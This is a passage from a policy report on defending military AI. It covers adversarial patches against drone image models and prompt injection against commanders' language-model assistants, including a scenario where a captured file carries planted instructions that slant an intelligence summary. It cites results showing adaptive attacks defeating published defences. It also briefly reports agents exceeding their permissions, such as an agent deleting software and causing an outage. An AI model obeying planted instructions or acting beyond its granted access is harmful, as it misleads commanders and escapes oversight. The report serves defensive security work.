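A printed decal changes an image far too much for this guarantee to apply. The two-metre decal in the study by Shrestha and colleagues covered roughly 36 by 36 pixels, or 3,888 colour values. If it altered each value by 100 brightness levels, the total change would be (100/255) × √3,888 ≈ 24, nearly 40 times the radius in the example.

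Adding enough noise to close this gap would make the picture unrecognisable. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the test would show with 99.9% confidence only that pA was at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A radius of 24 would therefore require σ to be more than 6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Camouflage that covers an entire vehicle would require an even larger radius, because it changes more of the image.

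Researchers have developed separate guarantees for patches, and *MRCert* (2026) is a recent example. Several of these methods move a mask across the image, covering one part at a time, and compare the model's answers. If the mask is large enough, it hides the whole patch in at least one position. The guarantee covers only patches of an assumed size and number, so it may not apply to a vehicle covered in camouflage or surrounded by several patches.

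Decoys defeat both kinds of guarantee for a different reason. An inflatable launcher looks like a launcher even in an unaltered image. The bound guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A smoothed model could therefore misidentify a decoy even with a large guaranteed radius.

An attacker can deceive a drone without altering its camera images. If someone sends the drone false satellite-navigation signals, its image model may correctly identify a lorry while its other software places the lorry on the wrong side of a border. A certificate for the image model would still be valid despite this error.

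### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Noise that hides an attacker's changes also hides useful detail. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---:|---:|---|
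| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

These results date from 2019, and newer models may lose less accuracy. They also don't cover military imagery, where a launcher may be only a few dozen pixels long and noise could erase the features that distinguish it from a lorry. A force has to measure the loss of accuracy on its own images, taken in the weather and lighting it expects.

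Whether hardening a model is worth the lost accuracy on normal images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary model misreads 2% of normal images and 90% of attacked ones, while a hardened model misreads 5% and 40%. The hardened model makes 3 more errors per 100 normal images and 50 fewer per 100 attacked images, so it makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than 3/53 of the images, or about 1 in 18. Few surveillance systems are likely to face that many attacks in peacetime, but one that monitors a few sensitive sites during a crisis might.

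A hardened model that misses more launchers but falsely detects fewer might be the safer choice for a system that proposes targets, even if its overall accuracy is lower. A force could also run the hardened and ordinary models together and send any disagreement to an analyst. This keeps the ordinary model's accuracy on most images. However, an attacker may find a pattern that fools both models, and in poor weather the analyst may receive more disagreements than anyone can check.

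### Cross-checking with different kinds of sensor

A printed pattern changes a vehicle's colours but may have little effect on its heat or radar reflection. A system with several types of sensor can use this difference. It first aligns the sensors' readings by place and time. Separate models then analyse each type of data, such as visible-light and thermal images, and a rule combines their answers.

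The choice of rule determines which error becomes more likely. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera's model 60% of the time and the thermal model 10% of the time, independently, whether trying to hide a launcher or fake one.

| Rule for reporting a launcher | False launcher reported | Real launcher missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both sensors must detect it | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 64% |
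| Either sensor may detect it | 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 64% | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% |

Requiring two sensors to agree on a detection protects against false alarms that could provoke escalation, but it makes hiding easier because the attacker has to defeat only one sensor. A force could send a drone back for another look when either sensor detects a target, but require detections from both before proposing a strike.

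These figures depend on the sensors failing independently. A decoy with a heater inside might fool both the camera and the thermal sensor, and adding a metal reflector could also fool a radar. False navigation signals would give every sensor on the drone the same wrong position. If one model merges all the readings, an attacker who deceives that model defeats the whole check, much as relying on a shared model defeated the two warning channels described earlier. Cross-checking still makes deception harder, because a convincing heated decoy takes more work to make than a printed sheet.

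### What GARD produced and what SABER is testing

DARPA has run two programmes on these attacks. DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced four public resources:

- Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences
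- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches against object detectors
- self-study material from Google Research, with "test dummies" that each represent a common approach to building defences.

GARD also supplied tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked for $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as it was ending. GARD's clearest public achievement is a better way to test defences. Turek called GARD's own defences state of the art, but DARPA's summary gives no figures for how well they work.

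Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from the premise that little is known about these attacks in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations were done in laboratory conditions. DARPA's *SABER* goes further, stating that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown.

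SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks a system as an adversary would. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year plan that begins with four months of preparation. The team then spends nine months on exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, repeats them with drones and writes up its methods. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An attacker might also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links.

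DARPA's red-team tests should be more realistic than most published experiments. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will have to consider several sensors at once, such as colour and thermal cameras on a drone. The team will attack with different amounts of inside knowledge, from full access to almost none, and DARPA will also judge it by its effect on a human supervisor's decisions. The programme assesses vulnerabilities and excludes defence, but the red team will share its findings with the people running the systems.

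Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No SABER results appear to be public yet, and they may remain unpublished because participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. A force that needs figures sooner can use GARD's public tools to design patches against its own detector, then print the patches and film them from the heights at which its drones fly.

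## Protecting language models that advise commanders

An attacker has to get a printed pattern into a drone camera's view to deceive it, but may be able to deceive a language model with only a paragraph in a document that an officer later asks it to summarise. This second kind of attack is called prompt injection, and armed forces create more openings for it as they give language models more to read.

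### Commercial models in the US military

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). The platform is for unclassified work, some of it sensitive. Gemini can draw on stored documents and Google searches there, which the department expected to reduce hallucinations. The searches also expose the model to text that anyone on the internet could have written.

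Staff could soon build their own agents, which answer questions like a chatbot but also carry out tasks, such as replying to emails or updating software. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised that anyone could make an agent without coding. By mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool appeared, staff had built more than 103,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Some of the most popular agents draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, and a person is supposed to review each draft.

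On 1 May 2026, DefenseScoop reported that eight companies had agreed to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's announcement lists better decision-making in complex operations as one of the aims. According to Breaking Defense, the agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems.

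ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. A week later, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) put the number of users at more than 1.7 million and argued that every extra user, password and software connection gives attackers another opening.

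Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). This limit offers less protection than it seems to, because a staff estimate drafted on an unclassified network can still influence an operation, and the May agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

### How a captured document could change an assessment

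Suppose soldiers recover a laptop from a rival's border post. One of its 40 files is a genuine order sending a brigade to the border for a ten-day exercise and then back to barracks. An analyst gives all the files to an intelligence assistant and asks what the rival intends.

In another file, a fuel inventory, a third state that wants the two countries to fight has planted instructions for any program reading the file to describe the exercise as cover for an attack and leave out the return date. The assistant follows these instructions and warns that a brigade is moving forward under cover of an exercise. The analyst's commander puts forces on alert, and the rival sees them deploy.

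The third state could have forged an invasion order instead, but the analyst might have opened it and recognised it as a forgery. A planted instruction can change how the assistant treats every file it reads along with it, including the genuine ones. The brigade's return date is still on the laptop, but the summary omits it. A rival preparing a real attack could use the same method to produce a reassuring summary.

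### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from information

The software around the assistant joins the developer's rules, the analyst's question and the captured files into one long sequence of tokens. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that nothing in this process treats an instruction differently from data. A label such as "the following text is a captured document" is only more tokens. Training can make the model more likely to obey the developer than the document, but it does not guarantee that the model will.

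In the title of his article, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, refers to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The attacker types a database command into a form that asks for something harmless, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by setting the command in advance, so that the database treats anything entered later purely as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this defense does not work for language models because ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data.

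Military documents make the problem worse because many of them consist of instructions. An assistant that reads a captured order has to report the instructions in it without following them.

Rules about who may alter a model do not help either, because a planted paragraph changes the model's answer without altering the model itself. In June 2026, for example, a presidential memorandum told agencies to ensure that nobody could disable, degrade or modify a military AI system without approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

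David C thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Early warning of nuclear attack is probably one such system.

### Tests in which attackers adapt

Developers have usually tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence, see which attempts fail and change them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted in this way. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

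The table gives their results for the main defences against prompt injection. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapting attackers |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
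| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also filters with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. More than 500 people also competed to defeat the defences. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

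Other studies also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but they differ on how much more often. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and others in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. That average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small open model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

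These attackers had advantages that a spy would lack. The automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a spy would not learn how a classified assistant had reacted. The spy could practise on the public versions of Gemini or ChatGPT, but the military versions may respond differently. Keeping the defence secret seems to help only a little, since an attack designed without knowledge of the MELON defence still succeeded against it 76% of the time.

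Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can make more attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent, though newer versions have since replaced that model. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some of the situations tested were probably much harder to attack than others. An attacker who gets only one try at each document can still plant instructions in a hundred documents.

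The experiments mostly measured whether a model took a forbidden action or printed a chosen phrase. These success rates may not apply to slanted judgments about a rival's intentions, which are harder to score.

### What the defences cost

Filters take little effort to install, and Nasr and colleagues think they are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. Their main drawback is false alarms, which were already more common than with the other defences. Many successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a stricter filter would also block more legitimate text. In a collection of captured orders, it might flag nearly everything. A force should send flagged passages to an analyst, because deleting them automatically could remove the most important order in the collection.

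Developers can train a model to rank instructions, putting the developer's rules first, the user's request second and any text in a document last. The analyst notices no extra work, but the developer has to repeat the training for every new model. Narisetty and colleagues report that fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an older model trained this way, scored 0.68 on one test and 0.75 on another, where 1 means the attacks always succeed. Two other models trained to resist prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign, also did their proper tasks less well when under attack.

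Separating the part of a system that reads untrusted text from the part that acts gives stronger protection. In a system called CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can block an attempt to send a secret to an address from a captured file. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in a standard test under attack, with no successful injection of the kind it was designed to stop, compared with 84% for the same agent without the defence. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it.

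Permission rules are easier to add. A system called Progent checks each action an agent attempts against a list of permitted actions and blocks the rest. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, where it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers caution that they tried only one adaptive attack, on a weak model, and that a stronger attack might succeed. Progent also blocks any action that the people writing the rules did not anticipate, even when the user wants the agent to take it.

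We have less evidence about how well these outside controls resist attackers who adapt. In November, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) still described such testing as limited for agents that use the web. Outside controls do have one clear advantage over filters, because an attacker cannot use persuasive text to change the rules in ordinary software. That advantage shrinks if a language model writes the rules, as it can in Progent.

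### Protecting a summary

Most of the stronger defences control actions, so they do little to protect an assistant whose only output is text. CaMeL could stop the assistant in the laptop example from emailing the files to a stranger. But the model that reads the files would still extract the information for the summary, and the planted paragraph could distort that information. MELON looks for suspicious actions, so it would not flag a false sentence in the summary.

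*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to make a model reveal hidden information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An assistant's judgment is much harder to protect than a secret, because software can look for particular secrets but nobody can list all the false conclusions an assistant might reach about a rival.

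Citations help an analyst catch some of these conclusions. If the assistant writes that the brigade has no planned return and cites the brigade's order, the analyst can open the order and find the return date. Citations do not expose omissions, because a summary that leaves out the date gives the analyst no claim to check. The assistant should therefore also list the files it did not cite, so that the analyst can read some of them.

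Checking an assistant's output takes time that the assistant was supposed to save. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* (2026) describes an agent, built by a Pentagon team for the White House's World Cup task force, that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Opening the sources behind such a report could easily take longer than producing it, which gives busy staff a reason to skip the check.

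A force can also stop one file from affecting how the assistant reads the others.

1. A model without tools reads each file separately and fills in fixed fields, such as unit, place, start date and end date.
2. Ordinary software rejects anything that does not fit, such as a sentence in a date field.
3. A second model writes the summary from the fields and never sees the files.
4. The software adds links to the original passages afterwards.

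In the example, the paragraph in the fuel inventory could corrupt only the inventory's own entry, and the brigade's return date would still reach the second model. However, the summary loses anything the designers did not make a field for, including the tone, hints and connections between files that analysts often use to judge intentions. The method therefore suits routine reports on movements and supplies better than assessments of what a rival's leaders want.

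To find out which file a language model's warning depends on, an analyst could give the model all the files, then repeat the request 40 times, leaving out a different file each time. If the warning of an attack disappears only when the fuel inventory is missing, the analyst should read the inventory closely. An honest document with uniquely important information would produce the same result, so the test can identify a file to examine but can't show whether anyone tampered with it. An attacker could defeat the test by planting the same manipulative paragraph in two files.

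Asking a different company's model is quicker. Lopez notes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (2026) that GenAI.mil's users can now get a second and third opinion. But agreement between models is weak evidence if they have all read the same planted paragraph. In the experiment on hidden information, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each eventually revealed every secret, although Claude took longer.

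### From an adviser to an agent

An assistant that can only write text can do harm only if someone believes what it writes. Each permission beyond that lets an instruction planted by an attacker take effect before anyone reads the assistant's output.

| What the assistant can do | What a planted instruction might cause | When a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | A false warning or false reassurance | Before acting on it |
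| Search databases and the web | A search that reveals to an outside website what the force is looking for | Often only after the search |
| Direct sensors | A drone flight over a disputed border | Possibly before the drone arrives |
| Change records | A school listed as a military site | Before someone uses the entry, if anyone notices |
| Send orders | Units moving or opening fire | Perhaps not in time |

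A false record can do more harm than its place in the table suggests, because other people and programs will treat it as the force's own information. If a second assistant reads the record a month later, the captured file that caused the error may be hard to find. Narisetty and colleagues advise treating an agent's saved notes and other agents' output as no more trustworthy than a web page.

Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read secret files and send messages could follow instructions planted in a document and send a war plan to the document's author. It could not do this without the ability to send messages, and it would have little to leak if it had seen no secrets.

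DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes Project Griffin, in which the US Army plans to have AI agents read data from its network sensors and automatically defend against intruders. An Army official warned that the Army would be exposed if adversaries attacked the agents. During a crisis, for instance, an attacker might trick an agent into cutting a working communications link, and commanders might mistake the silence for the start of an attack.

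### Setting an agent's permissions

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between two programmers. Under it, an assistant that has opened a captured file would have no more power than the enemy who may have written it. It could write a summary for the analyst, but it could not task a drone, edit a target list or send a message.

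This rule is inconvenient. An analyst who reads a file about a brigade's movement may want the assistant to send a drone to look. Under the rule, the analyst has to request the flight themselves or start a new session without the file.

The rule also depends on the software tracking where each piece of text came from. Many systems trust whatever the user types, so if an analyst copies a paragraph from the captured file into the chat window, the software may treat the enemy's words as the analyst's own. A force can reduce this risk by treating all pasted text as untrusted, but the assistant will then refuse some ordinary requests.

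A person has to approve each action that an agent may propose but not take. The approval screen should show the action, such as a drone's route on a map, and the documents that the agent had read. It should not rely on the agent's explanation, because a planted instruction could have shaped both the explanation and the action. If an agent requests approval hundreds of times a day, people will probably start approving actions without checking them, so it may be better to let fixed rules handle routine actions that a force can easily reverse.

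In 2026 tests, agents also exceeded their permissions without any outside attacker, as in the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, so access limits must cover the model itself. Breaking Defense describes a similar problem in ordinary commercial use, where an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly chose to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. The agent did not need anyone's permission, and the deletion caused a 13-hour outage.

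An agent's access often depends on whose password it uses. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* (2026) relays a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that a Pentagon contractor gave an unauthorised coding agent login details for the military's main unclassified network. The agent allegedly sent the login details and a map of the network to an outside website. The contractor's employer, Accenture, says an independent investigation found the claims without merit.

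An agent that uses a person's login can do everything that person can. A force should give each approved agent its own login, which gives access only to the files and tools needed for one task and expires when the task ends. If a planted instruction then takes control of an agent that summarises captured files, the attacker can access only those files.

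## Setting requirements and testing under attack

Every defence described so far fails against some attacks, so an official has to decide whether a system is secure enough for a particular job. To do that, the official needs written requirements and results from tests that imitate a determined enemy. The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write such requirements. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's leaders have ordered their staff to adopt new models faster than the armed services usually approve them.

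### What American law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The fiscal 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections deal directly with securing and assessing military AI.

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement an AI security policy for the whole department. The policy must address seven threats: serialization attacks (which hide malicious code in a model's file), model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring, and requirements for staff training. The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report any gaps to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

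Evasion attacks are not among the seven listed. The policy could still cover them, because the list is not exhaustive and the testing standards must protect systems against "unauthorized manipulation". But an office that used the list as a checklist could approve a drone's image model without testing it against a printed adversarial patch. Section 1512 does not name data poisoning either. Poisoning appears in the next section of the act, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it under Section 1512.

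*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, covering insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The Pentagon must then make its contractors follow the framework, and its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. Security should be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk from theft or tampering, so the framework could take escalation into account. But it must also prioritise the most capable AI systems. A small classifier that feeds a nuclear warning centre might rank low on capability even though an error in it could be extremely dangerous.

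When the Pentagon sets these rules for contractors, it must weigh reducing security risks against slowing AI development and deployment. The section calls for transparency about these trade-offs where feasible, but contains no formula for making them.

Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), created a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must use it to assess every "major" AI system. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, among other conditions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that some of the most powerful systems, with the most serious uses, may have only a few users. A warning model used by 40 watch officers could therefore escape mandatory assessment.

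| Deadline | Duty | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Adopt the AI security policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on existing security practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on each area of AI use | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 |
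| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major systems | 1533 |

Section 1513 sets no date for finishing its framework.

### What the Pentagon has published

By mid-November 2026, neither the section 1512 policy nor the report due in August appeared to be public. Both may exist, since the section does not require the Pentagon to publish them. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that the report was still due to Congress and that on 13 July the Pentagon had suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors. Congress had wanted the section 1513 framework to build on that programme.

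The most relevant public guidance, the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), dates from July 2025, five months before the NDAA passed. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 still refers software teams to that guide for AI security requirements. This suggests but does not prove that no newer policy had replaced it.

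The Pentagon may also struggle to find enough testers. Its cyber workforce is about 24,000 people short of its full strength of roughly 240,000, according to Vincent's *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (2026), which also reports that AI will become a mandatory part of that workforce's training. Section 1507 of the same NDAA protects some testing capacity by requiring the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests, as the Congressional Research Service explains. But the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee's draft of the next NDAA would give that office more work by making it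 responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI function against "adaptive adversaries".

### The pressure to move faster

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after the NDAA became law, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". He ordered officials to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told staff to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. A board that meets monthly can now waive any requirement not set by statute.

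In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, compares this order with current practice. The US Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software to run on a military network. Courtney thinks the waiver board will help only case by case, after a delay has already arisen.

The limit on the board's power may also protect testing less than it seems to. The NDAA requires the Pentagon to have a security policy and an assessment framework, but the Pentagon writes the individual tests. Officials could therefore argue that the tests are departmental rules, which the board can waive.

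Approving new models quickly can improve security. A newer model may resist attacks that defeat the old one, and a force that waits six months for approval has to keep using the old one. But the new model may have weaknesses of its own, and attackers can practise on the public version from the day it appears. Quick approval therefore makes most sense for tools whose mistakes staff can easily correct, and least sense for warning systems.

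Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed when it weighs speed against risks such as tampering, and they want Congress to check that the analysis takes those risks seriously. But Congress has not consistently favoured caution. The section headings in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* include both an AI incident-reporting programme and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

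### Britain's rules

In Britain, the cover note to the Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) calls for embracing AI "at pace" and for assuring staff, Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely and responsibly. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says teams must consider security from the design stage, address adversarial threats and monitor performance continuously. It says suppliers must give assurance about their products, including where their data came from.

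The ministry's later guidance for industry treats assurance as a repeated cycle, and Burges Salmon advises suppliers that they will need evidence about the whole system as well as the model. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. This makes it clearer who is responsible for a bad approval, but the officer still has to decide how much testing is enough. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

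### Turning the requirements into a test plan

American law and the Pentagon's test procedures are not yet aligned. Courtney writes that neither the NDAA nor the Pentagon's manual for testing AI makes red-teaming a formal stage of testing a model. A system could therefore pass its performance tests, including tests on unfamiliar inputs, and still fail under deliberate attack. He recommends making adversarial testing mandatory for every programme. Each armed service also decides for itself how many trials are enough and which attacks to try, so one service's approval has no formal standing with another.

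To see what a plan might contain, suppose a force wants to approve a monitor that studies satellite images and intelligence reports, then tells a watch team whether a rival's missile launchers have left their base. The testers first write down the outputs that must never occur, in terms that anyone can score. A ban on "misleading assessments" would be too vague. For this monitor, the list might include:

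- reporting launchers outside the base when all of them are inside
- reporting all launchers inside when some have left
- presenting an exercise as a real event
- citing a document that does not support the claim
- changing a database or sending a message without permission.

No test can prove that an output will never occur, so for each item the force needs to decide what rate of accidental failure it will tolerate and how capable an attacker the system must withstand.

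#### The attacker's knowledge and access

A result means little unless the plan states what the attackers knew and what they could reach.

| Simulated attacker | What they know | What they can reach | What their success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Roughly what the monitor does | Their own launchers, decoys and public websites | Many states could probably do the same |
| Outsider with a copy of the commercial base model | How that model responds to practice attacks | The same things | Secrecy about the military version gives little protection |
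| Former contractor | The design and its defences | The same things | The defences depend on secrecy |
| Insider | Everything | The training data or the model file | The force needs tighter access controls |

Testers can save time by first giving the red team full knowledge of the system but only an outsider's access. If the team still fails, attackers with less knowledge probably will too. If it succeeds, the testers can withhold one piece of information at a time to learn which ones the attack depends on.

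The plan should also state how many attempts the attackers get and what they see after each one. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances, so a model that "resists 95% of attacks" could be weak or fairly strong, depending on how many attempts the attackers had.

#### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed list of attacks is not enough, as Nasr and colleagues' tests showed. A better procedure has five steps.

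1. The developer stops changing the system and gives the red team its design.
2. The team runs known attacks to find out which ones the defences stop.
3. It studies why they failed, designs new ones and keeps trying until an agreed amount of time runs out.
4. The developer repairs the weaknesses.
5. A second team, which has not shared its methods with the developer, attacks the repaired system.

The second team matters because a developer can block the particular attacks it has seen without fixing the underlying weakness. The Pentagon's test manual already applies similar reasoning to data. Courtney notes that the manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

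#### Testing people and software together

The false report about the Chinese ship became more convincing when the analyst put it into a standard format. A test of the chatbot alone would have missed that step. Testers should therefore plant a false output and follow it from the model to the person who would act on it, with the usual forms, staffing and time limits. The watch team should not know which reports are false. A comparison group should work from the same evidence without the monitor, because people also make mistakes unaided.

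Such tests need many participants. Suppose that 5% of watch teams working alone would recommend an unjustified alert, and that the attacked monitor raises this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need about 75 teams in each group. A force that can spare only ten teams might still discover a serious problem, such as a missing warning label, but it could not measure the error rate precisely.

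#### Retesting after updates

Test results for one version of the monitor may not apply to the next. Repeating the whole plan for each version would be impractical. If full testing took ten weeks and a new model arrived every month, the testers would never finish with the latest one. They could instead run all their stored attacks on each new version, give a red team a few days to invent others, and repeat the human tests when the output has changed noticeably. Stored attacks alone are too weak a test because the developer may have trained the new version to resist them.

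Courtney proposes an "AI bill of materials", a standard record of a model's data, components, training history and red-team results. Testers could use it to see what an update had changed and decide what to retest. A force could also keep the last fully tested version in its warning systems while staff elsewhere use the new one, although this would conflict with Hegseth's order to support rapid updates at every level.

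The Department of War's general cybersecurity rules encourage officials to reuse one assessment across several systems. Reuse works better for the servers that run the monitor than for the monitor itself. Testing a model on counting lorries at a depot does not show how well it would count missile launchers when an enemy is trying to make it miscount them.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose that testers show the monitor 300 randomly chosen scenes and it makes no dangerous error. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

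p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, at least 95% of such tests would produce a failure. When a test produces no failures, this upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
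| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A failure rate of 1% may sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep that chance below 5%, each try could have at most about a 0.05% chance of success. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 5,840 trials, none of them successful.

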